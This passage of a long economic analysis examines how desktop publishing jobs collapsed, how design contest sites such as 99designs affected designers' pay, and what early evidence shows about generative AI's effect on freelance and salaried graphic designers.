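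Comparing desktop publishers with press operators gives a rough estimate of how much of the job loss was due to the decline of print. There were 35,000 desktop publishers in 2002, according to Edinformatics, and 87 percent fewer by 2025. The number of press operators fell by about 28 percent. At that rate, desktop publishers would have lost about 10,000 jobs instead of 30,000. By this estimate, the decline of print accounts for about a third of the loss.

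That share could be too low. Layout work, like typesetting, depends on the number of pages, not the number of copies, so desktop publishers lose work when a newsletter closes or moves online, even if press operators can fill the time with other orders. In its 2006–16 edition, the Bureau expected this to happen especially at small membership and trade organizations. But religious, civic, professional and similar organizations still employed about 500 desktop publishers in 2025. They can't have employed many more than 900 in 2016, because they were not among the five largest groups of employers, and the smallest of those five had 6 percent of the jobs. They therefore lost a smaller share of their desktop publishers than average, which is hard to explain if the move online was the main cause.

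Changes in training also suggest that the software became easier to use. In the 2006–16 edition, the Bureau wrote that employers preferred experienced applicants because it took a long time to become good at the work. The Bureau now says that on-the-job training takes about one month, usually after a two-year degree. Once a designer or an office assistant could learn page layout that quickly, employers had less reason to pay a specialist.

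There is little evidence that software replaced desktop publishers by laying out pages on its own. The Bureau lists the same duties in its 2016 and 2025 editions, though it may not have updated the text. Generative AI cannot have caused most of the decline, because more than half the jobs had gone by 2016. Better software did make pages quicker to produce, for desktop publishers and everyone else. Job counts cannot separate that effect from the effect of work moving to other occupations, but the move probably caused most of the job losses.

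Some desktop publishers may have kept doing the same work under another title, such as graphic designer, so the statistics may overstate the loss. Desktop publishing lost 18,000 jobs between 2010 and 2025, equal to 6 percent of the number of graphic designers employed in 2010. Even if all of those workers had become graphic designers, the increase would be hard to see in the total number of designers.

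### Pay held steady while the jobs disappeared

| Year | Median annual pay | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $32,340 | $55,100 |
| 2006 | $34,130 | $54,500 |
| 2010 | $36,610 | $54,000 |
| 2016 | $41,090 | $55,100 |
| 2025 | $55,290 | $55,290 |

Real median pay hardly changed in 21 years, even though about six in seven of the jobs disappeared, so someone tracking only wages would have missed the decline. Pay may have held steady because employers gave the simplest layout work to other staff first, which would have removed some of the lowest-paid jobs. At printing companies, however, median pay fell by about 8 percent after inflation between 2006 and 2016.

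### A new occupation that shrank faster than the old one

From 2006 to 2025, the number of prepress workers fell by 65 percent and the number of desktop publishers by 86 percent. A prepress worker who retrained as a desktop publisher in 2006 would have moved into the occupation that shrank more. Prepress workers also made printing plates, which requires equipment that customers rarely own, while a desktop publisher's main tool was software that anyone could buy.

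This matters for the claim that technology creates new jobs to replace those it destroys, as AI is now said to do. The claim was true of desktop publishing in 1996, at least for about half of the lost typesetting jobs. But someone who became a desktop publisher at 22 in 2000, when the Bureau expected the occupation to grow rapidly, was 47 when only 4,600 of the jobs remained. A forecaster judging how long such a job will last needs to ask whether the tool will always require a specialist or only until it gets easier to use.

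### Whether the Bureau usually expects change to be too slow

Desktop publishing was an unusually bad miss. The 1996 projection was 66 percent above the actual 2006 figure, while the average error for the occupations Wyatt examined was 31 percent in either direction. But the Bureau underestimated several other declines in the same period. Wyatt's comparison includes five office occupations that the Bureau expected to shrink by more than 10 percent:

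| Occupation | Projected change, 1996–2006 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Down 47% | Down 67% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | Down 38% | Down 32% |
| Computer operators | Down 32% | Down 55% |
| Statistical assistants | Down 17% | Down 71% |
| Word processors and typists | Down 15% | Down 73% |

Four of the five shrank more than expected, and the largest errors were for the two occupations with the mildest forecasts. Reclassification may have exaggerated some of these changes. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. The Bureau expected the number of film projectionists to fall by 45 percent, but it rose by 37 percent.

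Simpler methods would not have done better overall. Wyatt tested the Bureau's projections against four basic alternatives, such as extending past trends or assuming that each occupation would keep its share of total employment. The Bureau's projections were the most accurate on three of four measures. On the fourth, they got the direction of change right 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the assumption of constant shares.

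The Bureau of Labor Statistics did better at predicting whether occupations would grow or shrink from 2008 to 2018, getting the direction right 78 percent of the time. By that measure, a forecast of a small decline counts as fully correct even when most of an occupation disappears. The 2016 to 2026 forecast for desktop publishers will count as correct unless 10,000 of those jobs come back within a year.

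## Design contests and the market for cheap logos

From 2008, a small business that needed a logo could describe it on a website, offer a few hundred dollars and choose from dozens of finished designs. Usually only the winning designer earned anything. Many designers feared that these contests would push prices down until nobody could make a living from the work. Typesetters had lost their jobs when software let customers do without them, but these designers were competing with other designers, many of them in countries where $300 bought much more.

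The best-known contest site, 99designs, grew out of SitePoint, an Australian web forum whose members competed to answer made-up design briefs. The founders discovered that people with real projects would pay to post briefs of their own, and they made 99designs a separate company in 2008.

### How a contest works

A client writes a brief describing the business and the design it needs, then picks a package that sets the prize. Designers around the world submit designs, and the client's feedback helps them improve their work, according to 99designs' *What is a design contest?*.

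A standard contest lasts seven days. Designers can enter during the first four, while the client comments on the designs and rates them from one to five stars. The client then chooses up to six finalists, who revise their designs for three more days. The winner gets the prize, and the client gets the files and the full copyright.

Some contests end without a winner, because a client who didn't guarantee the prize from the start can reject every design after the first round and pay nothing. Once the final round begins, the client can no longer get a refund, according to 99designs' *What is the Final round?*.

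### What an entry is worth

If n designers each spend h hours on a contest and have equal chances of winning a prize V, their average pay is V / (n · h) an hour.

In LogoTournament's *The 10 @ 10 Logo Design Contest*, a video production company paid $275 and received 196 designs from 41 designers. If the winner received all of it, the designers earned an average of $6.71 each, or $1.40 per design.

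Many contests were smaller. Araujo (2013), in *99designs*, found that the median logo contest on that site drew nine designers. The logo contests studied in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross 2017) typically drew about 35. The table assumes three hours of work per designer and, for the first two rows, a prize of $299, the lowest standard logo prize Araujo lists.

| Contest | Prize | Designers | Average per designer | Average per hour |
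|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median size in Araujo's data | $299 | 9 | $33.22 | $11.07 |
| Typical size in Gross's data | $299 | 35 | $8.54 | $2.85 |
| The video company's contest | $275 | 41 | $6.71 | $2.24 |

The first row overstates what designers earned, because large contests involve more designers than small ones. Araujo's totals imply a mean of about 13 designers per contest, which would lower average pay to about $8 an hour. To earn $20 an hour, a designer would have to win one contest in five.

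In practice, designers' chances of winning were far from equal. Gross (2018) found in *Creativity Under Fire* that a five-star design improved a designer's chance of winning as much as ten four-star designs or nearly 2,000 one-star designs. Designers with high first ratings were 50 percent more likely to keep submitting than those with low ones, and heavy competition led even strong designers to stop. Weaker designers therefore probably spent less time on each contest than the winners did. That limits the wasted work but does not increase the prize money for which all the entrants compete.

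### The dispute over speculative work

Speculative work, or "spec" work, is work done without any assurance of payment. Designers' professional bodies opposed it well before contest sites existed. AIGA, the American professional association for design, updated its position in May 2009, when the internet was making the practice more common.

CreativePro's *AIGA Speaks Up on Spec* reproduces AIGA's position on speculative work, which is that clients risk getting poor work because designers can put little research or testing into a job that may pay nothing. AIGA also argued that designers risk exploitation and that both sides risk legal disputes over copyright and trademarks. Architects and advertising agencies prepare unpaid proposals too, but AIGA pointed out that their clients then pay the winner to develop the idea. In a logo contest, there is often no further work to pay for, because the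 client wants only the logo.

AIGA left the decision to individual designers, but Canadian associations were stricter. The code of ethics in RGD's *No Spec Resources* bars members from spec work, and DesCan, the Design Professionals of Canada, calls "crowdsourcing" a euphemism for it. DesCan advises clients to choose a designer based on past work or to pay every competing designer a fee.

The contest companies replied that some of their clients had never paid a designer before. In ArtsHub's *The winners and losers marketplace*, Alec Lynch, the founder of the Australian site DesignCrowd, said some might previously have used templates, do-it-yourself tools or their printing company. Contests for those clients took no work from designers. But Lynch acknowledged that other clients would have used agencies or freelancers, and he gave no figures for either group.

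Lynch also said that Australia had about 25,000 designers working full time in studios and at least 60,000 who had graduated but not found jobs. Contests gave those graduates a way into the profession, and their large number would help explain why so many people were willing to compete for small prizes.

99designs made a similar argument about access. Pip Jamieson of The Loop, a network for creative workers, had accused such sites of exploiting designers and devaluing their work. A 99designs spokesperson replied that designers succeeded there on merit, whatever their résumé, and that contests led to further work, according to Mumbrella's *99designs refutes claim crowd-sourcing is contributing to tough conditions for freelancers*. One designer had told the company that at least half of their contests led to more work, but the company had no statistics on how many designers found full-time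 jobs this way.

Later figures give some support to the argument that contests lead to further work. In the third quarter of 2018, 35 percent of designers' earnings on the site came from projects in which a client hired one designer directly, according to 99designs (2018). If contests had generated all of that direct work, it would have added about 54 percent to the prize money. That would raise the $8 an hour estimated above to about $12, but most entrants would still earn nothing.

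### Who won the prizes

Araujo collected 38,361 logo contests held on 99designs between 2010 and early 2012. They attracted 1.45 million designs from 63,049 designers. Of these designers, 84 percent never won and 8 percent won once. The remaining 8 percent, about 5,000 people, won roughly 87 percent of the contests, assuming one winner in each, and the most successful designer won 150.

Many of the 84 percent hardly tried. Two fifths of the designers entered only one contest, and in a contest with 13 entrants, 92 percent would lose even if everyone were equally good. But Araujo had data only on contests that ended with a winner, so designers' real chances were worse than these data suggest.

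Larger prizes mainly attracted more designers and did little to raise the average entrant's pay. Between the $200–400 and $400–600 ranges, the average prize rose by 67 percent and the median number of designers by 38 percent. Between $400–600 and $600–800, the prize rose by 40 percent and the number of designers by 72 percent. Over the two steps, both rose to about 2.3 or 2.4 times their starting levels, so the average entrant earned about as much from a contest in the $200–400 range as from one in the $600–800 range.

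Clients did benefit from offering larger prizes. Seventy percent of the cheapest contests produced at least one design that the client rated four or five stars, compared with 83 percent of the most expensive. Araujo attributes nearly all of the difference to the larger number of designers, because higher prizes did not lead each designer to submit more designs. Guaranteeing the prize also raised the average number of designers by 25 percent and the success rate from 63 to 77 percent.

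Araujo also concluded that designers do better by concentrating on a few contests. Araujo compared the least and most successful quarters of designers, apparently among those who had won at least once. The least successful entered about 100 contests each and won 2.3, earning an average of $3 per design. The most successful entered 14 and won 3.1, earning an average of $56 per design.

This comparison is partly circular. A designer who enters one contest and wins has a perfect success rate, so luck alone would put many people with few entries in the top group. Those people also inflate the $56 figure, which seems to weight each designer equally regardless of how many designs they made. A rough calculation from the top group's average entries and wins gives about $16 per design. Concentrating may still help, but these figures cannot show by how much.

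### Designers in poorer countries

A low prize can be worth much more to one designer than to another. CreativePro's *Can Graphic Designers Compete with Crowdsourcing?*, a 2016 opinion piece, gives the example of a $70 logo that takes up to ten hours to design. An American designer could earn as little as $7 an hour for that work. A designer in a developing country, the article suggests, might earn less than $70 in a 50-hour week.

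99designs' *First Global Study of Freelance Design Industry Spans 42 Countries* (2019), a survey with 11,204 respondents, gives some idea of where the competition came from. Among the 7,676 whose region was known, 44 percent were in the Asia-Pacific region, which includes Australia and Japan, and 12 percent were in North America. By contrast, Konrad (2012) reported in *99designs looks to conquer the European designer market* that the company did most of its business in the United States that year. The survey covered freelancers in general and counted people, so it does not show how much of the prize money went abroad.

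Maselli and Fabo (2015), in *Digital workers by design?*, compared earnings by country on CoContest, an Italian site for interior design. Customers received about ten proposals each, and the three best shared the prize, 70 percent for first place, 20 for second and 10 for third. The researchers gathered data on the 267 contests that had closed by September 2015 and studied the 516 designers who had submitted more than one project.

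On average, these designers submitted 4.8 projects, finished in the top three 0.7 times and earned €211 in total. They earned an average of €47 per submission. A survey by CoContest put the average working time per submission at 9.3 hours, which makes the pay about €5 an hour before tax. Average pay across all entrants was probably lower, because the sample leaves out 492 people who submitted only once, mostly without success.

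About 70 percent of the designers were Italian and 8 percent were Serbian, so the low-paid work did not attract only people from poorer countries. CoContest had started in Italy, and two thirds of its contests came from there. Maselli and Fabo also suggest that inexperienced Italian designers used the site to build a portfolio because they had trouble getting into the local profession. Sixty-two percent of the Italians earned nothing.

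Serbian designers did better, earning €69 per submission. The study gives the Italian figure as €36 in one table and €45 in another, so the Serbian advantage was somewhere between 55 and 93 percent. Using the lower Italian figure, Maselli and Fabo calculated how many submissions a month it would take to match average take-home pay in each country:

| Country | Average monthly wage | Earnings per submission | Submissions needed | Hours needed |
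|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €1,477 | €36 | 41 | About 380 |
| Serbia | €334 | €69 | 4.8 | About 45 |

The hours are the number of submissions multiplied by 9.3. An Italian designer would need to work 380 hours a month, which no one could do for long, while a Serbian designer would need little more than a week of full-time work.

The Serbian result is based on only 41 people, three of whom earned nearly two fifths of the group's total. CoContest was also far too small to support all 41. Paying them the average Serbian wage would have cost about €164,000 a year, but customers had paid only about €118,000 for all 267 contests since the site opened in 2012. Maselli and Fabo thought experienced Serbian designers could make a living from such contests if the market grew.

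Contests did not appeal to everyone in poorer countries either, even though the pay was worth more there. ArtsHub describes Grace Oris, a stay-at-home mother in Manila with little experience and no training, who began entering contests for fun and some cash. They led her to study design seriously and consider it as a career. After more than a year and a few hundred contests, she stopped because she felt they undervalued her work and encouraged clients to expect it for free. Her experience supports both the companies' claim that they opened the profession to newcomers and the professional bodies' complaint about how those newcomers were treated.

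### How large the contests became

In 2024 the chief executive of 99designs said that designers had earned over half a billion dollars through the site, according to Designboom's *How Designers Are using AI as a creative tool*. Spread over about 16 years, that is roughly $31 million a year worldwide. Earlier totals from Konrad, Mumbrella, 99designs (2016) and the company's 2018 announcement show how the business grew:

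| Date | Total paid to designers | Average per year since previous total |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | $38 million | |
| November 2013 | $63 million | $20 million |
| July 2016 | $150 million | $33 million |
| December 2018 | $250 million | $41 million |
| 2024 | $500 million | About $45 million |

The company's highest reported rate was $50 million in a little over a year, up to December 2018. All these totals include direct projects as well as contests.

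Figures for other sites are scarce. According to Konrad, the German site 12designer had 120 to 130 contests running in 2012, while 99designs had about 1,600. CoContest was smaller still. DesignCrowd and the American site Crowdspring were bigger competitors, so the estimates below assume that all other sites together paid designers as much as 99designs did, which is a guess and probably too high.

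For comparison, American employers pay graphic designers around $13 billion a year, assuming 200,000 employees earning an average of $65,000. Including freelancers would raise the total. The next table treats every contest client as American, which exaggerates the effect on American designers.

| Assumption | Annual amount | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 99designs, average over 16 years | $31 million | 0.2% |
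| 99designs, highest reported rate | $50 million | 0.4% |
| Highest rate, doubled to allow for other sites | $100 million | 0.8% |
| The same, if each dollar replaced $5 of ordinary fees | $500 million | 3.8% |

The last row matters because contests were cheap. If a client spends $300 on a contest instead of hiring a designer for $1,500, that designer loses $1,500. The true ratio of lost fees to contest spending is unknown, and it is zero for clients who would otherwise have used a template.

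Counting projects instead of dollars avoids the problem of price. When total payments to designers stood at $150 million, the site had handled more than 750,000 projects, and Vator calculated that designers had received an average of about $200 for each. The company was then paying out $3.5 million a month, which at that average implies about 210,000 projects a year. If each had replaced 20 hours of an American designer's work, the site would have displaced about 2,100 full-time jobs, or about 1 percent of 200,000.

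Contests were therefore never large enough to test the fear that they would displace designers as an occupation. A loss of 1 percent, or even 4 percent, spread over several years would be almost impossible to detect in the employment figures. Those figures would look much the same whether contests had taken no work from American designers or every contest had taken a job from one.

The effect could still have been severe for freelancers who specialized in logos for small businesses. More than 60 percent of the open contests in Araujo's study were for logos, so any losses would have been concentrated in that work. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the market for small-business logos before 2008, but suppose it was worth $500 million a year to American designers. Contests could then have taken all of it while reducing the occupation's income by less than 4 percent.

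### Cheaper designers without automation

Contests also differ from typesetting machines and desktop publishing in that they increased the work that went into a logo instead of reducing it. A client who might have hired one freelancer now had nine or 35 people working on the same job, most of them for nothing. Some of these sites later added software that makes logos automatically.

In the simple model of productivity and employment, automation raises A, the amount each worker produces. Contests instead lowered w, the pay for an hour's work. When w falls, the price falls too, and the amount of work rises as long as demand responds to price at all. The extra work goes to people who accept the lower pay, and they may live in another country. Even a much larger contest industry might therefore have lowered the rates that established freelancers could charge without reducing the number of designers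 worldwide.

Evidence on those rates is thin. Real median pay for graphic designers in the United States hardly changed between 2005 and 2015, but that figure covers only employees. Jamieson's criticism followed a survey which found that freelancers had trouble turning contract work into permanent jobs, which is a different problem from falling rates. Vator repeats a claim by 99designs that more than half of its "earning designers" made twice the median income of their home country, but that excludes everyone who entered contests and won nothing.

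A 2019 survey by 99designs found that only 5 percent of respondents freelanced out of necessity. But the company recruited them by email, social media and advertising, and designers who had already given up freelancing were unlikely to answer. A better test of the effect of contests would compare what the same freelancers charged for similar logos before and after 2008. A researcher would still have to separate that effect from the effect of the recession, which began at about the same time.

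## What AI has done to design work so far

AI has taken over some of the simplest and cheapest design work, and freelancers who sold that work have lost jobs and income. The effect on the occupation as a whole is much harder to see. The official count of US graphic designers fell by about 2 percent between 2022 and 2024, a drop small enough to have several other explanations.

### An AI logo maker on a contest site

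Designers on one contest site were competing with AI before image generators became widely available in 2022. The site introduced a system that made simple logos, so clients could use it instead of running a contest. *Threatened by AI* (Lysyakov and Viswanathan, 2023) examined how the designers reacted.

The researchers studied people who were active on the site both before and after the launch, and compared them by the kinds of contests they had entered before it. Some had mainly entered contests for simple, lower-tier logos, while others had also tried complex logos or other kinds of design. Clients with more complex requirements usually offered larger prizes, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers' Jobs* (2022), so the tiers differed in pay as well as difficulty.

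The software took a significant amount of the lower-tier work. Some designers who had depended on simple logo contests left the site, and others kept entering them. Designers with broader experience moved toward the complex contests, where the software did not yet compete.

Past winners submitted many more designs to each contest, and their designs became more complex and more emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful designers entered a wider range of contests but did not change the quality of their work.

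When good designers respond to automation by moving from simple contests to complex ones, the number of complex contests stays the same and more people compete in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complex contest has a $900 prize and attracts 20 designers who spend five hours each. Their average pay is $9 an hour. If five more designers arrive from the simple contests and everyone now spends six hours trying to stand out, the average drops to $6. The newcomers may still earn more than before if they win often, but the designers who were already there earn less unless there are more contests or bigger prizes.

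The study may also understate how many people left, because its sample includes only people who were active after the software arrived and so misses anyone who quit right away. The safety of complex work depended on what the software could do at the time, and Viswanathan expected the software to improve and take over more tasks.

### Freelance markets after image generators

Clients post many kinds of jobs on general freelance marketplaces, so researchers can compare work that AI does well with work that it can't do.

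Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu made that comparison on a leading platform, and Hasan (2026) summarizes their results in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Job posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

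The comparison group matters because a weak economy would reduce demand for both kinds of work. But the relative fall can be larger than the actual drop in posts. If posts for manual-intensive work rose by 10 percent while posts for writing and coding fell by 13 percent, the relative fall would be 21 percent. Post counts also don't measure how much paid work disappeared, because a single logo and a set of fifty illustrations each count as one job.

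Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on a large hiring platform. Those in occupations more exposed to generative AI lost both contracts and earnings, according to Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*. Top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, and some evidence suggested they did worse.

That seems to conflict with the contest study, in which successful designers adapted best. One reason may be that the logo maker handled only simple designs, while image generators could produce some of what highly rated freelancers sold. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Lysyakov and Viswanathan described how successful designers changed their behavior, which does not show that they kept earning as much.

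Competition among freelancers can make a fall in demand worse. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analyzed every job post, bid and completed transaction on a leading platform from September 2021 to August 2023. It grouped similar jobs and compared the groups by how closely the work matched what language models can do. In the groups with the closest match, demand fell more than the supply of freelancers, so the average job attracted more bids. As an invented example, if clients post 17 percent fewer jobs and 10 percent of freelancers stop bidding, each remaining job attracts about 8 percent more bids.

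Liu and colleagues studied ChatGPT, so their results apply mainly to writing and programming, but they also found that some freelancers moved into programming, as some designers could. ChatGPT had made programming jobs easier to do, and freelancers with good ratings and high earnings per bid were the most likely to start taking them. Those jobs paid an average of $345, compared with $239 for other work, and the people who switched earned more. Print designers made a similar move when they learned to design for screens, but AI was reducing demand for programmers too.

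These percentages all cover roughly the first year of tools that have improved a great deal since. In 2022, image generators still had trouble spelling the words in a logo. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effect in 2026, which could be larger because the tools are better, or smaller because clients have learned which jobs still need a designer.

### What freelancers say about prices

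Between May and August 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of whom worked in design and media. Ten of the 11 used generative AI in their work, and seven said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers.

One of them, a graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can make one in 15 minutes at most. A student who had left graphic design for academic writing said the freelancers he knew once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charged one, two or three. He blamed this first on inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone else, and second on AI and template services such as Canva.

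Taken literally, the two accounts are not quite consistent. Cutting the job from three eight-hour days to 15 minutes would make a designer 96 times as fast. If competition had passed that whole saving on to clients, a five-dollar logo would cost about five cents, but the price fell by only 40 to 80 percent. The old figure of three to five days probably included time spent waiting for the client, and the 15 minutes probably leave out discussing the brief and making changes, which AI has not eliminated.

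Clients can push prices down just by saying they could use AI. A woman who does search engine optimization and social media marketing said clients offered less for a design because, they told her, they could do it with AI. Another participant said many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she has to redo it.

Hasan calls the result an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to keep up with the others, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, everyone's work looks easier and prices fall. This is how workers experience the process in the simple model of productivity and employment, where competition passes savings on to customers. Freelancers as a group will earn less unless clients order enough additional work to make up for the lower prices.

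The interviews can't settle that. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, and one of those three worked in design. Most participants were students Hasan had found through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Everyone also needed an active profile, which excluded people who had already given up freelancing. The losses could therefore be worse than these accounts suggest.

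Some of the remaining work is fixing what AI produces. Rajpal, drawing on an interview study still in progress, reports that clients try AI first for routine jobs, then hire freelancers to check and correct the output for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal compares this with translation, where agencies pay people less to repair a machine's draft than to translate from scratch, even though finding errors in fluent text can take more care. Prepress workers similarly went from making pages to checking the files customers sent in. Rajpal predicts that better AI will eventually take over the corrections too.

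### The official count of graphic designers

National job figures change more slowly than freelance markets, and they leave out people who sell logos in the evenings after another job. The price of cheap logos could therefore fall steeply without changing the official number of designers.

The latest count in the table below comes from O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, which also gives national figures. Each count includes the self-employed.

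| Year | Graphic designers | Projection made from that count |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 279,200 | 316,500 in 2020 |
| 2022 | 270,900 | 279,800 in 2032 |
| 2024 | 265,900 | 271,500 in 2034 |

The number of graphic designers fell by 5,000, or 1.8 percent, in the first two years after image generators spread. If it had grown steadily toward the level projected for 2032, it would have been about 272,700 in 2024, 2.5 percent higher than it was.

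Each time, the Bureau has projected growth and the occupation has shrunk, including in the twelve years before generative AI could have had much effect. The projected growth has also become smaller. For 2024 to 2034 it is 2 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for all occupations, according to Adobe.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics is similarly cautious about creative work in its projections for 2025 to 2035, warning that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook*, which republishes the Bureau's figures, puts job growth for that whole group at 1.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for all occupations and 4.2 percent for art directors, who supervise designers.

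These projections make only a limited allowance for AI. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the Bureau assumes technology will raise productivity at about its historical rate, and adjusts an occupation only when there is convincing evidence of a change. The Bureau considered image and video generation, and arts and design is one of the areas where it made the most changes. But its method still assumes that AI will not transform design within ten years.

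The Bureau also began sorting occupations by their exposure to AI in August 2026, but the categories are of little use for graphic designers. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, most of the five measures behind them cover language models but not image generation, and the ones that estimate what AI could do are based on technology from mid-2023 or earlier.

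Graphic designers' pay shows no sign of a collapse. Their median pay rose from $61,300 in May 2024 to $62,960 a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2.7 percent increase was close to the rate of inflation. But these figures exclude freelancers, and desktop publishers' median pay also held steady while most of their jobs disappeared.

### Estimates of AI's effect on employment

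Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that the United States lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses. Graphic design firms are among the businesses in an unusual downturn after years of stability.

Graphic design jobs can account for only a small part of the total, however, because film, television and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs and publishing more than 70,000. That leaves a few tens of thousands for broadcasting, streaming, graphic design and everything else. Industry figures also include the receptionists and accountants at a design firm but leave out designers who work for a bank or a supermarket chain.

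In *AI and the US labour market*, an analysis for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) looked instead at American occupations, sorting them by the risk that AI will replace the people in them. They put graphic designers in the high-risk group. Employment in that group fell by more than 4 percent on average between 2019 and 2025, while it rose by 13 percent in low-risk occupations such as electricians and high school teachers. After accounting for differences between industries, the gap was still about 15 percentage points, and it had widened faster since the launch of ChatGPT. They found no significant difference in wage growth between the groups.

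The risk index is adapted from one from 2021, before image generators spread, so its high-risk ratings could not have been based on jobs already lost to those tools. But the comparison starts in 2019 and does not measure whether employers used AI. Anything else that has favored electricians over economists and designers since then, including the pandemic, could have contributed to the gap.

Economists at Goldman Sachs tried to separate occupations in which AI replaces people from those in which it helps them. Their *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that AI reduced net job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. It added about 9,000 jobs a month where it mainly helped workers, which implies that it removed about 25,000 a month elsewhere. Interior designers often have to visit the site, which graphic designers seldom do, and the analysis gives these visits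 as one reason that AI can more easily help interior designers than replace them.

Goldman Sachs says graphic designers have seen "some displacement" but gives no number. The overall estimate of 16,000 jobs lost a month, or 192,000 a year, at least shows what would be plausible. Graphic designers hold about 0.16 percent of American jobs, so their proportional share of the losses would be only about 300 a year. If AI hit them ten times as hard as the average worker, they would lose 3,000 jobs a year, or about 1 percent of the occupation. The number of typesetters fell by about 9 percent a year from 1986 to 1996. For graphic designers to decline that fast, they would have to account for about an eighth of all the estimated job losses.

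Such estimates depend heavily on which occupations are included. In 2024 the Bureau listed 18 occupations as examples of those AI might affect. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, their combined employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, or by 1.6 percent without medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing with health care.

### Interest rates, offshoring and the decline of publishing

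Image generators and ChatGPT spread while the Federal Reserve was raising its main interest rate, from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by the summer of 2023. Higher rates lead companies to postpone new products and advertising campaigns, which both need designers, so a decline in design work that began in 2022 is not enough to show that AI was the cause.

Interest rates explain the later losses less well. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, but Politano finds that creative industries were still losing jobs two years later, at an increasing pace. Rates also probably don't explain the freelance results, unless they reduced demand for images and text much more than for other work on the same platform.

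Offshoring could reduce the number of American designers even without AI, and remote work and online marketplaces have made it easier. But if work had simply moved from the United States to cheaper countries, freelancers in Bangladesh should have benefited. Hasan's participants instead described basic tasks disappearing and prices falling. This evidence is weak, since they could be getting more jobs at lower prices, but it suggests that cheaper labor is not the full explanation.

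Publishing has been losing newspaper and magazine jobs for decades, including some designers' jobs. The number of graphic designers fell by about 0.25 percent a year from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 1,400 from 2022 to 2024, but it fell by 5,000. Based on these counts, there is reason to attribute at most the other 3,600 lost jobs, or 1.3 percent of the occupation, to something new. Even those would be explained if a few thousand designers had started calling themselves interface designers, whom the Bureau counts separately.

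Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment grew. But concerts and theaters were still recovering from the pandemic for part of that period, and social media draws audiences away from films and magazines with or without AI.

AI is therefore the best explanation for the early losses on freelance platforms, where researchers had a comparison group. It probably contributed to the downturn in creative industries. The official count of graphic designers up to 2024 would be about the same without AI.

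### Junior designers

If employers respond to AI by hiring less rather than dismissing people, beginners will be affected first. Layoff announcements suggest that employers are doing this. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which companies attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, less than a third of the monthly effect the bank's economists estimated in April. Companies may misreport their reasons for layoffs, but the difference is what one would expect if most of the effect came from employers leaving vacancies unfilled.

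A later Goldman Sachs analysis, from August 2026, of more than 800 occupations found that pressure on hiring was strongest for entry-level workers, according to City AM's *Goldman*. The effect on the labor market as a whole was still small. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* reports that advertising, which employs many designers, was one of the industries where employment had fallen sharply below its earlier trend.

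Young people's unemployment is usually about twice the national rate, even in good years. The Miami Herald's figure of 8.3 percent for Generation Z in June 2026, also about double the national rate, is therefore less informative than it looks. Young people also face a "low-hiring, low-firing" job market, according to the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who considered AI's overall effect on young workers small outside a few industries (Fortune, 2025).

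Economists also disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring that does exist. Moder and Pommer cite research on American payroll records that found falling employment among junior workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. But they also cite Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who found that the jobs most exposed to generative AI tend to be ones people can do from home. Employers may instead have become less willing to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. Graphic design fits both explanations, since designers can use AI and work from home.

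For designers, the evidence that beginners do worse comes largely from what freelancers say. A web developer Hasan interviewed said that AI had replaced all the junior positions in firms and that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people. But freelancers had reason to emphasize beginners' troubles. Of the 16 who said AI was replacing work, 11 thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners, people doing simple tasks or people in another field.

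The results for top-rated freelancers point the other way but don't contradict the rest. A top-rated freelancer may lose income because there is less work to win, while a company may keep its senior designer and stop hiring assistants. Junior designers have probably fared worse at getting salaried jobs. A few years without junior hiring would hardly show in an occupation of 265,900 people, most of whom are already established. Similarly, no count of displaced workers includes the young people who never became printers after 1974.

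### Designers or typesetters after 1985

So far, the number of graphic designers has followed neither group closely.

| Group | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Typesetters | 1986–1996 | Down 8.9% |
| Designers, broad category | 1985–1993 | Up 1.4% |
| Graphic designers | 2010–2022 | Down 0.3% |
| Graphic designers | 2022–2024 | Down 0.9% |

They are much closer to the designers of the 1980s than to the typesetters, though the number of designers was rising then. Two years is a short period, however. In 1987, two years after PageMaker came out, the Bureau still expected typesetting employment to grow.

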